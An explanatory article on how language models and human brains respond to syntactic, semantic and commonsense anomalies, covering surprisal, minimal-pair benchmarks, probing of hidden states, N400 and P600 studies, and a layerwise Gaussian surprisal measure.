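# Syntactic, semantic and commonsense anomalies inside language models, compared with the N400 and P600 brain responses

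## What are the three kinds of anomaly, and why look for them inside a language model?

A linguistic anomaly is a place where a sentence goes wrong. "The boy eat the sandwich" has a syntactic anomaly, because its grammar is wrong, and "The house eats the sandwich" has a semantic one, because its meaning is wrong. "The customer served the waitress" is grammatical and makes sense, but it has a commonsense anomaly because it describes something that rarely happens. A fluent speaker notices all three and can usually tell that they differ. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from large amounts of text to give each possible word a probability in its context. They usually give an anomalous word a low probability, but that number alone doesn't identify the kind of anomaly. Researchers have therefore examined the stages of computation inside the models to find out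 whether the three kinds affect them differently.

Bai Li, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *How is BERT surprised?*, defined the three kinds, partly by the change that would repair the sentence:

- Morphosyntactic anomaly: an error in the inflected form of a word, such as the missing ending in "the boy eat the sandwich" or the wrong verb form in "the boy eaten the sandwich". Changing the inflection of one word repairs the sentence.
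- Semantic anomaly: a violation of a selectional restriction, which is a requirement that a verb places on its arguments (its subject and objects). "Eat" needs a living subject, and a house is not alive. Replacing the offending argument with a suitable word of the same class, "house" with "girl" for instance, repairs the sentence.
- Commonsense anomaly: a sentence that describes an atypical or implausible situation but is otherwise acceptable. The definition names no repair, though in "the customer served the waitress" swapping the two nouns brings back the usual event.

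Semantic and commonsense anomalies can be hard to tell apart. Researchers studying how people process language gave readers the sentences "Corey's hamster entertained a nearby backpack" and "Corey's hamster lifted a nearby backpack". Bai Li and colleagues class "entertained" as a semantic anomaly because a backpack has no mind to entertain. They class "lifted" as a commonsense anomaly because people can lift backpacks but a hamster is too small to do it. Li and colleagues deliberately kept the classes narrow, since grammar alone can go wrong in agreement, question formation or the placement of words like "ever", and each failure might affect a model differently.

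### Disputed borders

The linguist Noam Chomsky drew the best-known line between grammar and meaning in 1957, with two arrangements of the same five words. "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" makes no sense, yet English speakers recognise it as a well-formed sentence. "Furiously sleep ideas green colorless" makes no sense and is not a sentence either. (The scrambled string is ungrammatical without being a morphosyntactic anomaly, since no single change of inflection would mend it.)

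Outside such clear examples, linguists have no widely accepted test for telling ungrammaticality from semantic anomaly, as Bai Li and colleagues acknowledge, and some reject the division altogether. The disagreement is about selectional restrictions, and the philosopher Poppy Mankowitz reviews the rival accounts of them in *Category Mistakes Electrified* (2023). Chomsky later treated these restrictions as part of syntax. On his account, the mental dictionary marks "number" as an abstract noun and "red" requires a noun without that mark, so "the red number" breaks a syntactic rule. "The house eats the sandwich" would then have more in common with "the boy eat the sandwich" than the three-way division suggests, because both break syntactic rules. Shalom Lappin holds that a sentence that violates a selectional restriction is syntactically fine but semantically defective, because it has no truth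 value in any possible world. Ofra Magidor holds that such a sentence is meaningful and even true or false, but sounds odd because it presupposes something that the people in the conversation do not take for granted. She therefore considers the defect pragmatic, a matter of how speakers use sentences in context.

The border between semantics and world knowledge is no firmer. A well-known experiment used the sentence "The Dutch trains are … and very crowded", with "yellow", "white" or "sour" in the gap. Dutch trains are yellow, so "white" is factually false, while "sour" seems not to apply to trains at all. But the fact that trains have no taste is arguably a fact about trains, not only about the word "sour".

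Reading times gave some support to a real difference between selectional restrictions and other knowledge. Warren and McConnell tracked people's eyes as they read that a man used a strainer to drain the thin spaghetti, a blow-dryer to dry it, or a photo to blackmail it. Blackmail requires a victim with a mind, and readers' eyes rested longer on the spaghetti from the first fixation. The blow-dryer sentence, which was only implausible, had a somewhat delayed effect. Warren and McConnell concluded that comprehension gives selectional restrictions priority over other knowledge. However, *Effects of world knowledge on the prediction of upcoming verbs* cites a growing number of experiments in which people also used their knowledge of typical events quickly, so the difference in timing may not hold in general.

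The three classes can still be useful in experiments. But linguists cannot separate them neatly, so a model that also failed to do so would not be doing worse than they do.

### Surprisal and what it leaves out

The usual measure of how unexpected a word is for a model is its surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives the word in its context:

surprisal(word) = −log₂ p(word | context)

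Surprisal is measured in bits when the logarithm is base 2. A word with probability 1/8 has a surprisal of 3 bits, and a word with probability 1/1,024 has a surprisal of 10 bits. Because the probabilities of successive words multiply, their surprisals add, so these two words in a row have a total surprisal of 13 bits.

After "The cats won't", the verb "eat" is a normal continuation, "eating" has the wrong inflection, and "bake" violates a selectional restriction, since cats do not cook. If a model gives "eating" and "bake" a probability of 1/1,024 each, both have a surprisal of 10 bits, so surprisal alone does not distinguish the grammatical error from the semantic one. An uncommon but acceptable verb, such as "relinquish", could also have a surprisal of 10 bits.

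Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, give this problem a mathematical form. They treat the probability of a string of words *s* as the joint product of a message *m* that someone wanted to express and a variable *g*, which is 1 if the speaker followed the grammar and 0 if the speaker made an error:

P(s) = Σ P(s | m, g) · P(g | m) · P(m), summed over all messages and both values of g

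A string can therefore be improbable because few people would want to express its message, or because it contains an error. GPT-2, a model that OpenAI released in 2019, assigns a higher surprisal to the grammatical "The moons emerge" than to the ungrammatical "The moon emerge". People write far more often about one moon than about several, and here the rarer message raises surprisal more than the missing "-s" on "emerge" does.

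Linguists deal with this by comparing minimal pairs, each made up of an acceptable sentence and an anomalous one that differ only in the feature under test. In the formula, let ε be the small chance that a speaker makes an error and K the number of different errors available. The grammatical sentence then has a probability of about P(m) · (1 − ε), and its partner with a single error has about P(m) · (1 − ε) · ε/K. Dividing the second by the first cancels the message and leaves ε/K. If ε were 1/100 and K were 10, the error would make a string 1,000 times less probable, or about 10 bits more surprising, whatever the sentence was about. Without matching, a grammatical sentence whose message was 2,000 times rarer would be less probable than the anomalous one, as in the example of the moons.

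Hu and colleagues tested the consequences on 280,000 sentence pairs in English and Chinese. When they pooled the English sentences instead of comparing them in pairs, the models' scores for grammatical and ungrammatical sentences overlapped heavily. Even with the best of five scoring methods, a randomly chosen grammatical sentence outscored a randomly chosen ungrammatical one at most 75 percent of the time. Within matched pairs, the models scored the grammatical sentence higher about 80 percent of the time.

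The standard collection of such pairs is the Benchmark of Linguistic Minimal Pairs (*BLiMP*), which Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues introduced in 2019. It has 67 sets of 1,000 English pairs, grouped into 12 grammatical phenomena. A typical pair is "The cats annoy Tim" and "The cats annoys Tim", and a model scores a point when it gives the acceptable sentence the higher probability. A program generates the pairs by filling linguists' templates with words from a vocabulary of over 3,000 items, which tightly controls length and wording. Some sentences are odd, such as "Sam ran around some glaciers", but both members of a pair share the oddity, so it does not affect the comparison. When 20 people judged samples from every set, their majority choice matched the benchmark's labels 96.4 percent of the time.

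Researchers using minimal pairs know which fault lowered the probability, because they put it there, but they don't know how the model arrived at the lower number. BLiMP, for example, contains both agreement errors and violations of selectional restrictions, such as "Amanda was respected by some picture". Even if a model gets both right, its probabilities don't show whether it used the same internal process for both or a different one for each.

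### Layers, hidden states and probes

A language model first splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, or list of numbers. The model then recomputes each token's vector in a series of layers, each time mixing in information from the vectors of other tokens. A token's vector after a given layer is its hidden state at that layer. The base version of BERT, a Google model that researchers have studied in great detail, has 12 layers, and each hidden state consists of 768 numbers. The word "bear" starts with the same vector whether it is a noun or a verb, but the vectors for the two uses become different as the layers add information from the neighbouring words.

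The model converts hidden states into word probabilities only after the last layer. Surprisal in the ordinary sense is therefore a property of the output, and measuring an anomaly's effect at layer 3 or layer 9 requires another method.

Language models differ in which surrounding words they can use. BERT and its successor RoBERTa process the whole sentence at once. In training, they predicted missing tokens from the words on both sides. GPT-2, like most later models, works from left to right and predicts each token from the preceding ones alone. In "the house eats the sandwich", a left-to-right model computes its hidden states for "house" without using "eats", so the clash between the two words can affect only the hidden states from "eats" onwards. In BERT, it can alter the hidden states of every word, including "house". The two types of model also need different tests. To compare "likes"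 and "like" in "The boy … music", a researcher can give BERT the full sentence with a blank for the verb, but GPT-2 must predict the verb from "The boy" alone.

Researchers most often examine hidden states with a probe, a small classifier they train to detect some property from them. Bai Li reviews the method and its weaknesses in *Integrating Linguistic Theory and Neural Language Models* (2022). To probe for grammaticality, a researcher collects one layer's hidden states for many sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical, trains the classifier on some of the sentences and tests it on the rest, leaving the language model unchanged. The simplest version, a linear probe, multiplies each number in the hidden state by a weight, adds up the results and checks whether the total exceeds a threshold. Training a probe on each layer shows where the property is easy to read. In 2019, Ian Tenney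 and colleagues used a more elaborate probe on BERT and found that syntactic tasks drew mostly on the middle layers, while tasks about meaning drew more on the upper ones. This gave some reason to expect grammatical and semantic anomalies to appear at different depths.

However, high accuracy may mean either that the hidden states carry the property in a readable form or that the probe is powerful enough to learn the task by itself. To separate the two, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed training the same probe on a randomised version of the task, which it can solve only by its own learning, and subtracting that accuracy from its accuracy on the real task. Linear probes did best by this measure, which is one reason researchers favour them. Bai Li notes that researchers still have not agreed on a best method. Even a sound probe shows only that the information is present, and the model may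 not use it to compute its output.

### The comparison with the brain

The idea of sorting anomalies by the response they cause came from research on people. In an electroencephalogram (EEG), electrodes on the scalp, usually 32, 64 or 128, record the summed electrical activity of large populations of neurons. The response to a single word is too small to see amid the brain's other activity. Researchers therefore mark the exact moment each word appears, cut out the stretch of recording that follows, and average many such stretches from the same experimental condition (Beres, 2017, *Time is of the Essence*). Fluctuations unrelated to the word cancel out, leaving the event-related potential (ERP), a wave with positive and negative peaks. Researchers name most of these peaks, or components, by their polarity and approximate timing in milliseconds.

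The N400 is a negative-going component that peaks about 400 milliseconds after a word. The P600 is a positive-going component that starts about 500 milliseconds after a word and often peaks near 600.

An ERP thus varies in more ways than surprisal does, because it has a polarity, a time course and a distribution over the scalp as well as a size. According to Mankowitz, researchers generally take a difference in polarity or scalp distribution as a sign of distinct neural processes, and a difference in size as a sign of the same process engaged to a different degree. These are assumptions, and the electrodes miss many neural processes because they detect only large groups of neurons that are active together and suitably arranged. Within those limits, ERPs could still show that two equally unexpected anomalies differ in kind.

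Early experiments linked the N400 to semantic anomalies and the P600 to grammatical ones. Later work revised that pairing, but it had already raised the question of whether language models also respond differently to different kinds of anomaly. Such differences might appear across a model's layers, a dimension that the output probability lacks.

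## What do the N400 and P600 respond to, and why was the first answer revised?

In the 1990s, the evidence suggested that semantic anomalies raise the N400 and grammatical anomalies raise the P600. "Raise" here means that the component is larger after the anomalous word than after a comparable word in an acceptable sentence. Ordinary words also produce an N400, but it is smaller when the context makes them predictable. This rule still describes many results, but from 2003 onwards several laboratories found senseless sentences that raised the P600 and left the N400 unchanged. The main current accounts no longer assign one component to meaning and the other to grammar.

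### Two kinds of error, two responses

Kutas and Hillyard (1980), in *Reading Senseless Sentences*, discovered the N400 while studying surprise. Earlier work had shown that unexpected events usually produce a positive wave, the P300, some 300 to 600 milliseconds later. Participants in the 1980 study read 160 seven-word sentences, one word per second. In the first experiment, a quarter of the sentences ended with a moderately odd word, as in "He took a sip from the waterfall". In the second, the last word was odder, as in "He took a sip from the transmitter". In the third, all the endings made sense, but a quarter of the final words appeared in larger letters.

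The large letters produced late positive waves, as surprising stimuli usually do. The odd words produced a negative wave, the N400, which began about 250 milliseconds after the word and peaked at about 400. Endings like "transmitter" and endings like "waterfall" both produced an N400, but it was substantially larger for "transmitter" endings, although raters had found both kinds highly unexpected (6.96 and 6.28 on a seven-point scale). People can drink from a waterfall, so that sentence is closer to a commonsense anomaly, while the "transmitter" sentence is closer to a semantic one.

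The result left open whether every kind of linguistic error would produce an N400. In *Event-related brain potentials to grammatical errors and semantic anomalies* (Kutas and Hillyard, 1983), 17 adults read passages from children's books about turtles, weather and cats. Of the 365 sentences, 97 contained a word that made no sense in its place, such as "socks" in "mammals such as dogs or socks". Another 104 contained a grammatical error, usually a wrong inflection, as in "As a turtle grows its shell grow too" or "Ice begins to grew". The senseless words produced a clear N400 both in the middle and at the end of sentences. The grammatical errors produced only a small, inconsistent negativity with a different distribution over the scalp.

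Kutas and Hillyard considered whether readers had missed the grammatical errors, which hardly affected the meaning. They thought this unlikely, because they had warned the readers in advance and nearly all of them reported noticing many errors. But they acknowledged that more blatant errors, such as reversed word order, might affect the recordings more.

In 1992, Lee Osterhout and Phillip Holcomb reported a positive brain response, the P600, to errors in sentence structure. In "The broker persuaded to sell the stock", the verb "persuaded" lacks an object, so the sentence goes wrong at "to". This raised a P600 compared with sentences such as "The broker planned to conceal the transaction". Grammatical sentences that mislead readers about their structure also raise a P600. For example, "The broker persuaded to sell the stock was sent to jail" can mean that someone persuaded the broker to sell,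 but readers find this out late.

Peter Hagoort, Colin Brown and Jolanda Groothusen extended the finding to Dutch in 1993. Verbs that disagreed with their subjects, as in the Dutch equivalent of "The spoiled child throw the toys on the floor", produced a positive shift that started about 500 milliseconds after the verb. Wrong word order, as in "the expensive very tulip", had the same effect.

These experiments used unrelated sentences for the two kinds of anomaly. The N400 and P600 could therefore still have been parts of one long response to difficulty, with different parts visible in different experiments. Ainsworth-Darnell, Shulman and Boland (1998), in *Dissociating Brain Responses to Syntactic and Semantic Anomalies*, tested this by crossing the two kinds of anomaly. Darnell, in *Discriminating Between Syntactic and Semantic Processing*, a working paper that preceded theirs, describes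 the design, which gave each sentence four versions:

- Acceptable: "Lee introduced his dog to everyone at the big party."
- Syntactic anomaly: "Lee introduced his dog everyone at the big party."
- Semantic anomaly: "Lee introduced his dog to entrances at the big party."
- Both: "Lee introduced his dog entrances at the big party."

If the two components are independent, both should appear in the last version, which contains both anomalies. In the working paper, which reports data from 32 students, the missing "to" raised the P600 and "to entrances" raised the N400, as the rule predicts. The doubly anomalous version raised a clear N400, but its P600 was only marginally significant, and only at the front of the head, whereas the P600 is usually strongest towards the back. Darnell concluded that both components had appeared, but these results are too weak to support that. In 1999, Osterhout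 and Janet Nicol again tested the two kinds of anomaly separately and together, changing only the verb, and reported both components after doubly anomalous verbs.

Darnell also raised a rival explanation, that the two components might reflect how hard a sentence is to repair. A reader can easily supply the missing "to", but would have to guess which person or animal should replace "entrances". She answered that ease of repair may coincide with the division between syntax and semantics. In that case, the components would still distinguish the two kinds of sentence, but they would not show that the brain has separate processes for grammar and meaning.

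Other experiments confirmed the basic pattern. In *Distinct patterns of neural modulation*, Kuperberg, Holcomb and colleagues (2003) asked participants to judge whether sentences were plausible. Morphosyntactic anomalies increased the P600, while pragmatic anomalies, which conflicted with world knowledge, increased the N400. *Brain potentials elicited by prose-embedded linguistic anomalies* found the same contrast in continuous prose, regardless of the readers' task.

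Researchers disagreed from early on about whether the P600 was specific to language. Coulson, King and Kutas argued in 1998 that it belongs to the same family as the P300, which follows rare or informative events of any kind. Osterhout and Hagoort (1999), in *A Superficial Resemblance Does Not Necessarily Mean You Are Part*, replied that the two are at least partly distinct. If Coulson and colleagues were right, the P600 would not be specific to grammar, and a semantic anomaly could also increase it.

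### Senseless sentences that raise a P600

In 2003, Gina Kuperberg and colleagues reported a P600 after sentences such as "Every morning at breakfast the eggs would eat", which are grammatical but semantically anomalous. Researchers came to call this response the "semantic P600", as Kuperberg, Brothers and Wlotko recount in *A Tale of Two Positivities and the N400* (2020).

Kim and Osterhout (2005), in *The independence of combinatory semantic processing*, used sentences such as "The hearty meal was devouring", which produced a P600 but no N400. This sentence fits two of the three definitions. It violates a selectional restriction, because a meal cannot devour anything, and it is also a morphosyntactic anomaly, because changing "devouring" to "devoured" repairs it. The grammar allows only a reading in which the meal does the devouring, but the meanings of the words suggest that someone devoured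 the meal. Kim and Osterhout's interpretation is that readers followed the meanings, so the verb's ending looked like the mistake. Kim and Sikos describe this as evidence that semantic cues can sometimes prevail even when the syntax is unambiguous.

Under that interpretation, the rule would still hold, since the P600 would follow an error of grammar, although only an apparent one. It could also cover role reversals, sentences in which two participants swap their usual roles. *Retrieval (N400) and integration (P600) in expectation-based comprehension* (Aurnhammer, Delogu and colleagues, 2021) cites a Dutch example, "De vos die op de stroper joeg" ("the fox that hunted the poacher"). At the verb, the N400 was about the same as in the normal version, where the poacher hunts the fox, but the P600 was larger. John Hoeks and colleagues had reported a P600 without an N400 in 2004 for other Dutch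 sentences, such as one that translates word for word as "The javelin has the athletes thrown". In each case, readers might have understood the sensible version and then taken the word order for a mistake.

The javelin sentence is a semantic anomaly, since throwing requires a living agent. The fox sentence is a commonsense anomaly, like "the customer served the waitress". It doesn't break a requirement of its verb, because foxes do hunt. If the fox sentence were typical, commonsense anomalies would raise the P600 without changing the N400.

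But other commonsense anomalies raise the N400. In Hagoort and colleagues' 2004 ERP study of the sentences about Dutch trains, the false word "white" produced an N400 much like the one after "sour". Falsehood itself cannot be the cause either. In an experiment Kutas and Hillyard mention, Ira Fischler and colleagues used sentences of the form "An X is a Y" and "An X is not a Y". The negativity between 300 and 500 milliseconds increased whenever the two nouns did not belong together, whether the sentence was true or false, so a true statement such as "A robin is not a truck" would also raise it.

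### The restaurant and the menu

Francesca Delogu, Harm Brouwer and Matthew Crocker found a way to produce both patterns with the same word. In a German experiment from 2019, which Brouwer, Delogu and colleagues (2021), in *Neurobehavioral Correlates of Surprisal in Language Comprehension*, describe, they used three versions of a short story:

- "John entered the restaurant. Before long, he opened the menu."
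- "John left the restaurant. Before long, he opened the menu."
- "John entered the apartment. Before long, he opened the menu."

The first version is normal and the other two are implausible. In the second, the menu is unexpected because John has already left, but it is still closely related to the restaurant. In the third, the menu is both unexpected and unrelated to the setting. The design separates how likely a word is to come next (expectancy) from how closely its meaning relates to the preceding words (association).

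The word "menu" produced a larger N400 only in the apartment story. When John had left the restaurant, the N400 was no larger than in the normal version, even though readers rated the story as implausible. Association can therefore keep the N400 small even when a word is unexpected. This also helps to explain the result for the fox and the poacher, because "hunted" is closely related to both, whichever comes first. The restaurant result is harder to reconcile with Kim and Osterhout's interpretation, because changing an inflection or swapping the roles would not make "he opened the menu" fit a story in which John has left.

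*On the limits of LLM surprisal as a functional explanation* (Krieger, Brouwer and colleagues, 2025) corrected for component overlap and found that both implausible versions raised the P600. Electrodes record summed activity, so an N400 that has not faded when a P600 begins cancels part of the P600's positive voltage. For example, an N400 effect of −2 microvolts and a simultaneous P600 effect of +2 microvolts would add up to zero, so the averaged waves for the two conditions would look identical. The problem is worst where the N400 is large, as in the apartment story.

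Overlap may also have affected the older experiments. Kutas and Hillyard looked for a late positivity between 600 and 900 milliseconds after words like "transmitter", their strongest semantic anomalies, and found no significant one. These words also produced the largest N400s, which could have hidden a P600.

### The same error from a different speaker

Even for grammatical errors, the P600 can depend on who is speaking. In a 2012 experiment by Adriana Hanulíková and colleagues, Dutch people listened to a native speaker and to a Turkish speaker of Dutch. Both used the wrong article with some nouns, such as "het cultuur" for "de cultuur", a common mistake among foreign learners. The error produced a P600 when the native speaker made it but not when the Turkish speaker did, according to the summary in *A model of rational interlocutors* (Wu and Cai, 2026). The listeners had no general difficulty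 with the accent, since a semantic anomaly, "a thick evening" where the context called for "a thick blanket", produced about the same N400 for both speakers.

Sendy Caffarra and Clara Martin found a more selective effect in 2019, when Spanish listeners heard native and British speakers of Spanish. English speakers often get the gender of a Spanish noun wrong ("la color" for "el color") but are much less likely to combine a plural article with a singular noun ("los color"). Both errors produced a P600 when native speakers made them. The number error still produced a P600 when British speakers made it, though a later one, but the gender error produced an N400 instead. A poor recording or a strong accent would have affected the response to both errors, so listeners must have taken into account which mistakes to expect.

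The effect also occurs with errors of meaning. In a third experiment, Spanish listeners heard that someone's favourite breakfast included "a hospital with a lot of milk". The N400 appeared whether the speaker was native or foreign, but the late positivity appeared only when the speaker was native. Wu and Cai interpret the positivity in all these studies as a sign that listeners are trying to repair what they heard. On this reading, listeners try less hard when they already expect the speaker to make mistakes.

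### Retrieval, then integration

Brouwer, Aurnhammer, Crocker and their colleagues explain the N400 and P600 as signs of two steps in the processing of every word. The first step is retrieval, in which the brain recovers the word's meaning from long-term memory. The second is integration, in which it combines that meaning with its interpretation of the sentence or story so far. They write the steps as two functions, the second of which takes the result of the first as its input:

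retrieve(word form, context) → word meaning [N400]

integrate(word meaning, context) → updated interpretation [P600]

Retrieval is easier when a word is likely or closely related to what came before, so both expectancy and association should reduce the N400. Integration is harder when the new interpretation is unexpected, unclear or implausible. Association should not make integration easier, because mentioning a restaurant does not make it more plausible that someone would open the menu after leaving.

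Brouwer and colleagues turned the account into a small artificial neural network. It has a vocabulary of 16 words and a simplified world in which a single character, Kevin, enters and leaves places such as a church and a cinema. The network has one layer for retrieval and another for integration. The predicted N400 is the amount by which the retrieval layer changes when a word arrives:

N400 = 1 − cos(retrieval layer after the word, retrieval layer before it)

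The cosine is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. If the layer's state were (1, 0) before the word and (0.8, 0.6) after it, the cosine would be 0.8 and the predicted N400 would be 0.2. If the state after the word were (0, 1) instead, the predicted N400 would be 1. Applying the same formula to the integration layer gives the predicted P600.

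The network also yields a surprisal value for the new interpretation given the previous one, rather than for a word. This surprisal is closely linked to the predicted P600. Brouwer and colleagues connect both the surprisal and the P600 to reading times, since readers slow down when a word makes the story implausible.

A network with only 16 words can show that the account is coherent, but not that the brain works this way. Aurnhammer and colleagues tested the main prediction directly. They presented 40 German speakers with sentences from a set of 140, each with four versions. In a literal translation, one version reads "Yesterday sharpened the lumberjack, before he the wood stacked, the axe". Replacing "sharpened" with "ate" makes the axe a semantic anomaly. Having the lumberjack watch a movie instead of stacking wood removes a word related to the axe without changing how well the axe fits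 the main verb.

The N400 was larger both when the lumberjack ate the axe and when he had watched a movie. The P600 responded only to the change of verb. An exploratory analysis also suggested that the P600 grows gradually as a word becomes less expected. Krieger and colleagues report that a later experiment found it also grows gradually as plausibility falls.

The materials excluded several other explanations for the P600. German articles clearly marked who did what, so readers could not confuse the roles. The axe was grammatically acceptable as the verb's object. The verbs did not lead readers to expect one particular noun, so a failed guess about the next word was an unlikely cause. The result is strong evidence that a semantic anomaly can produce a P600 without any apparent grammatical error.

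For the three kinds of anomaly, the account makes these predictions:

- A morphosyntactic anomaly should mainly raise the P600. The meaning of "eat" is about as easy to retrieve in "the boy eat the sandwich" as that of "eats" in the correct version, but the word is harder to integrate.
- A semantic anomaly should raise the P600, and the N400 too unless the word is closely associated with its context.
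- A commonsense anomaly should do the same, with a P600 that depends on how implausible the situation is.

The account treats semantic and commonsense anomalies as the same kind of anomaly. It relies on component overlap to explain why some anomalies have no visible P600, which makes it harder to refute, because a missing P600 counts against it only if the experimenters have controlled for the preceding N400. To explain the accent experiments, it must also assume that listeners expect a foreign speaker's mistakes and so integrate them more easily. This is a reasonable extension, but the network does not include it.

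### Conflict with the reader's assumptions

Kuperberg, Trevor Brothers and Edward Wlotko give the P600 a narrower role. They argue that readers and listeners have a model of the person communicating and of the world that person is describing. In most experiments, this would be a model of a literal English speaker describing things that can really happen. When a word conflicts with this model, readers at first fail to fit it into their picture of the situation, and this failure triggers the P600. They may then go back and reinterpret or repair the sentence.

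Kuperberg and colleagues distinguished such conflicts from ordinary surprises in an experiment with three-sentence stories. In one story, lifeguards hear about sharks near a beach, and the text continues, "Hence, they cautioned the…". When other participants completed stories like this one, an average of 71 percent supplied the expected word, here "swimmers". The experimental versions continued with "swimmers", "trainees" or "drawer". Almost nobody suggested either of the last two, so they are about equally unexpected, but only "drawer" is impossible, because a drawer cannot be cautioned. Other stories, about two men who receive unspecified news, used the same verb without making any particular noun likely.

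The experiment produced three different effects:

- The N400 was smaller for the word that readers expected.
- "Trainees" in the lifeguard story produced a positivity at the front of the head. The researchers take this as a sign that readers successfully revised their picture of the situation.
- "Drawer" produced a positivity at the back of the head, the P600.

In the lifeguard story, "trainees" and "drawer" had nearly the same probability, and the researchers had also matched the words' general relatedness to the preceding text. A measure of improbability alone would not predict that one word produces a positivity at the front of the head and the other at the back.

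The conflict account explains the accent experiments easily. A listener who expects a foreign speaker to choose the wrong article experiences no conflict when the speaker does so, but does when the same speaker makes an unusual mistake. A morphosyntactic anomaly should therefore raise the P600 only when it conflicts with what the listener expects of the speaker. A semantic anomaly should raise it when the sentence describes something impossible, and a commonsense anomaly should raise it if the reader regards the situation as impossible. If the reader finds the situation merely unusual, the commonsense anomaly should produce an N400 and, where the context strongly suggested another word, perhaps a frontal positivity.

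An experiment by Wu and Cai fits this distinction. Mandarin listeners heard a man's voice say that he was going to have a manicure, which goes against a stereotype, or that he had once been pregnant, which goes against biology. The statement about the manicure produced an N400, and the one about pregnancy produced a late positivity instead.

The two accounts disagree most clearly about implausible events that could still happen. The story in which a person opens a menu after leaving a restaurant produced a P600, even though he could have taken a menu with him. This result and the way the P600 varies gradually with plausibility favour the integration account over a response reserved for impossible events. However, integration alone does not explain why unexpected but plausible words have their effect at the front of the head. The accounts are partly compatible, since a conflict with the reader's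 model would also make a word hard to integrate.

### The N400 as semantic prediction error

A third account mainly concerns the N400. Milena Rabovsky and colleagues treat it as a semantic prediction error, the difference between the meaning the brain has predicted and the meaning the next word conveys. Kuperberg and colleagues similarly describe a word's meaning as a set of features, such as being alive or being able to move, and think the N400 reflects the features that the context had not already activated.

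The prediction is about a word's features rather than one particular word. Readers expect "birthday" at the end of "He bought her a pearl necklace for her…", so "collection" violates a strong expectation. "He looked worried because he might have broken his…" creates no strong expectation, and "collection" is one of many possible endings. Earlier experiments summarised by Kuperberg and colleagues found that the N400 to "collection" was equally large in both sentences. The brain had not predicted the features of a collection in either sentence, and wrongly predicting "birthday" in the first did not make the N400 larger.

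On this account, a morphosyntactic anomaly should have little effect on the N400, because "grow" and "grows" have nearly the same meaning. Kutas and Hillyard found such a small effect for grammatical errors. Semantic anomalies should usually have a large effect, since a word like "transmitter" shares few features with anything people sip from. The effect of commonsense anomalies should depend on which features the context has activated. "Menu" would produce a small N400 after any mention of a restaurant if that mention had activated the features of menus and the brain had not yet taken into account that John had left. The account needs a separate explanation for the P600.

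The retrieval-effort and prediction-error accounts predict similar N400 results in most of these experiments, and the data above do not distinguish between them. Kutas and Kara Federmeier concluded in their 2011 review that no standard dichotomy fits the N400. It responds to properties both within and outside language. Aurnhammer and colleagues note that it also varies with how common a word is and how many similarly spelled words exist, neither of which involves an anomaly. Researchers have interpreted it as retrieval, as integration and as a mixture of the two. A large N400 is therefore not a reliable sign of a semantic anomaly, and readers can show a small one even when a sentence does not make sense to them.

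### Responses to each kind of anomaly

The table gives the main results by kind of anomaly. Morphosyntactic anomalies produce the most consistent response, a P600, although it depends on the speaker. Semantic anomalies can increase the N400, the P600 or both. Commonsense anomalies have no single characteristic brain response, so none can serve as the standard for judging whether a language model treats them as a separate kind.

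| Kind of anomaly | Example | Response | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morphosyntactic | "The spoiled child throw the toys" (in Dutch) | P600 | Hagoort, Brown and Groothusen |
| Morphosyntactic | "het cultuur", native speaker | P600 | Hanulíková and colleagues |
| Morphosyntactic | "het cultuur", foreign speaker | No reliable P600 | Hanulíková and colleagues |
| Morphosyntactic and semantic | "The hearty meal was devouring" | P600, no N400 | Kim and Osterhout |
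| Semantic | "mammals such as dogs or socks" | N400 | Kutas and Hillyard |
| Semantic | The lumberjack ate the axe | N400 and P600 | Aurnhammer and colleagues |
| Semantic | "The javelin has the athletes thrown" (in Dutch) | P600, no N400 | Hoeks and colleagues |
| Commonsense | Dutch trains are white | N400 | Hagoort and colleagues |
| Commonsense | The fox hunted the poacher | P600, no N400 | Dutch experiment cited by Aurnhammer and colleagues |
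| Commonsense | John left the restaurant and opened the menu | P600 after correction for overlap, no N400 | Delogu and colleagues |
| Commonsense | John entered the apartment and opened the menu | N400, and P600 after correction for overlap | Delogu and colleagues |

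## How can surprise be measured at each layer of a model?

A language model produces word probabilities only at its output, so finding the layer where an anomaly first has an effect requires a measure that works at every layer. In 2021, Bai Li and colleagues introduced a measure that compares each hidden state with the hidden states the same layer produces for ordinary text.

### Word predictions from inner layers

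Tsipidi, Kiegeland and colleagues (2026), in *Probing for Reading Times*, write the final step of a left-to-right model, from hidden state to word probabilities, as:

p(next word | context) = softmax(W · g(h) + b)

Here h is the last layer's hidden state and g is a final adjustment, such as rescaling. The matrix W and the vector b convert the result into one score for each word in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that add up to 1.

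The logit lens obtains probabilities from an earlier layer by feeding its hidden state directly into this final step, skipping the remaining layers. Because training fits W and b only to the last layer, the probabilities may be meaningless at layer 2 or 3, although Tsipidi and colleagues note that they are interpretable at many layers in practice. The tuned lens applies a correction, learned separately for each layer, before the final step. *Large Language Models Are Human-Like Internally* (Kuribayashi, Oseki and colleagues, 2025) uses both lenses.

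Both lenses measure how well a layer predicts a word. With a model like BERT, this normally means replacing the word with a mask, so the model never sees the anomalous word. Li and colleagues instead gave the model the complete sentence, including the anomalous word, and measured how unusual the resulting hidden states were.

### Fitting a Gaussian to ordinary text

Li and colleagues described each layer's ordinary hidden states with a multivariate Gaussian, the extension of the bell curve to many dimensions. It is a cloud of points that is densest at its centre and thins out at a different rate in each direction. For one layer, the procedure is:

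1. Run about 1,000 ordinary sentences through the model and record the layer's hidden state for every token.
2. Compute the mean μ of these hidden states and their covariance matrix Σ, which is the average of (x − μ)(x − μ)ᵀ over all recorded hidden states x. The matrix contains the variance of each of the 768 numbers in a hidden state and the extent to which each pair of numbers varies together.
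3. Run a new sentence through the model and record its hidden states at the same layer.
4. Give each token a score G, the negative logarithm of the Gaussian's density at the token's hidden state y.
5. Add up the scores to obtain the sentence's layerwise surprisal.

In symbols, a sentence of n tokens has the layerwise surprisal:

G₁ + G₂ + … + Gₙ, where Gᵢ = −log p(yᵢ | μ, Σ)

The ordinary sentences come from the British National Corpus, which contains about 100 million words of written and spoken English. According to the published code, *layerwise anomaly* (2021), the researchers chose them from a sample of 4 million words. The sentences average 15.1 tokens each, so 1,000 of them give about 15,000 hidden states for each layer.

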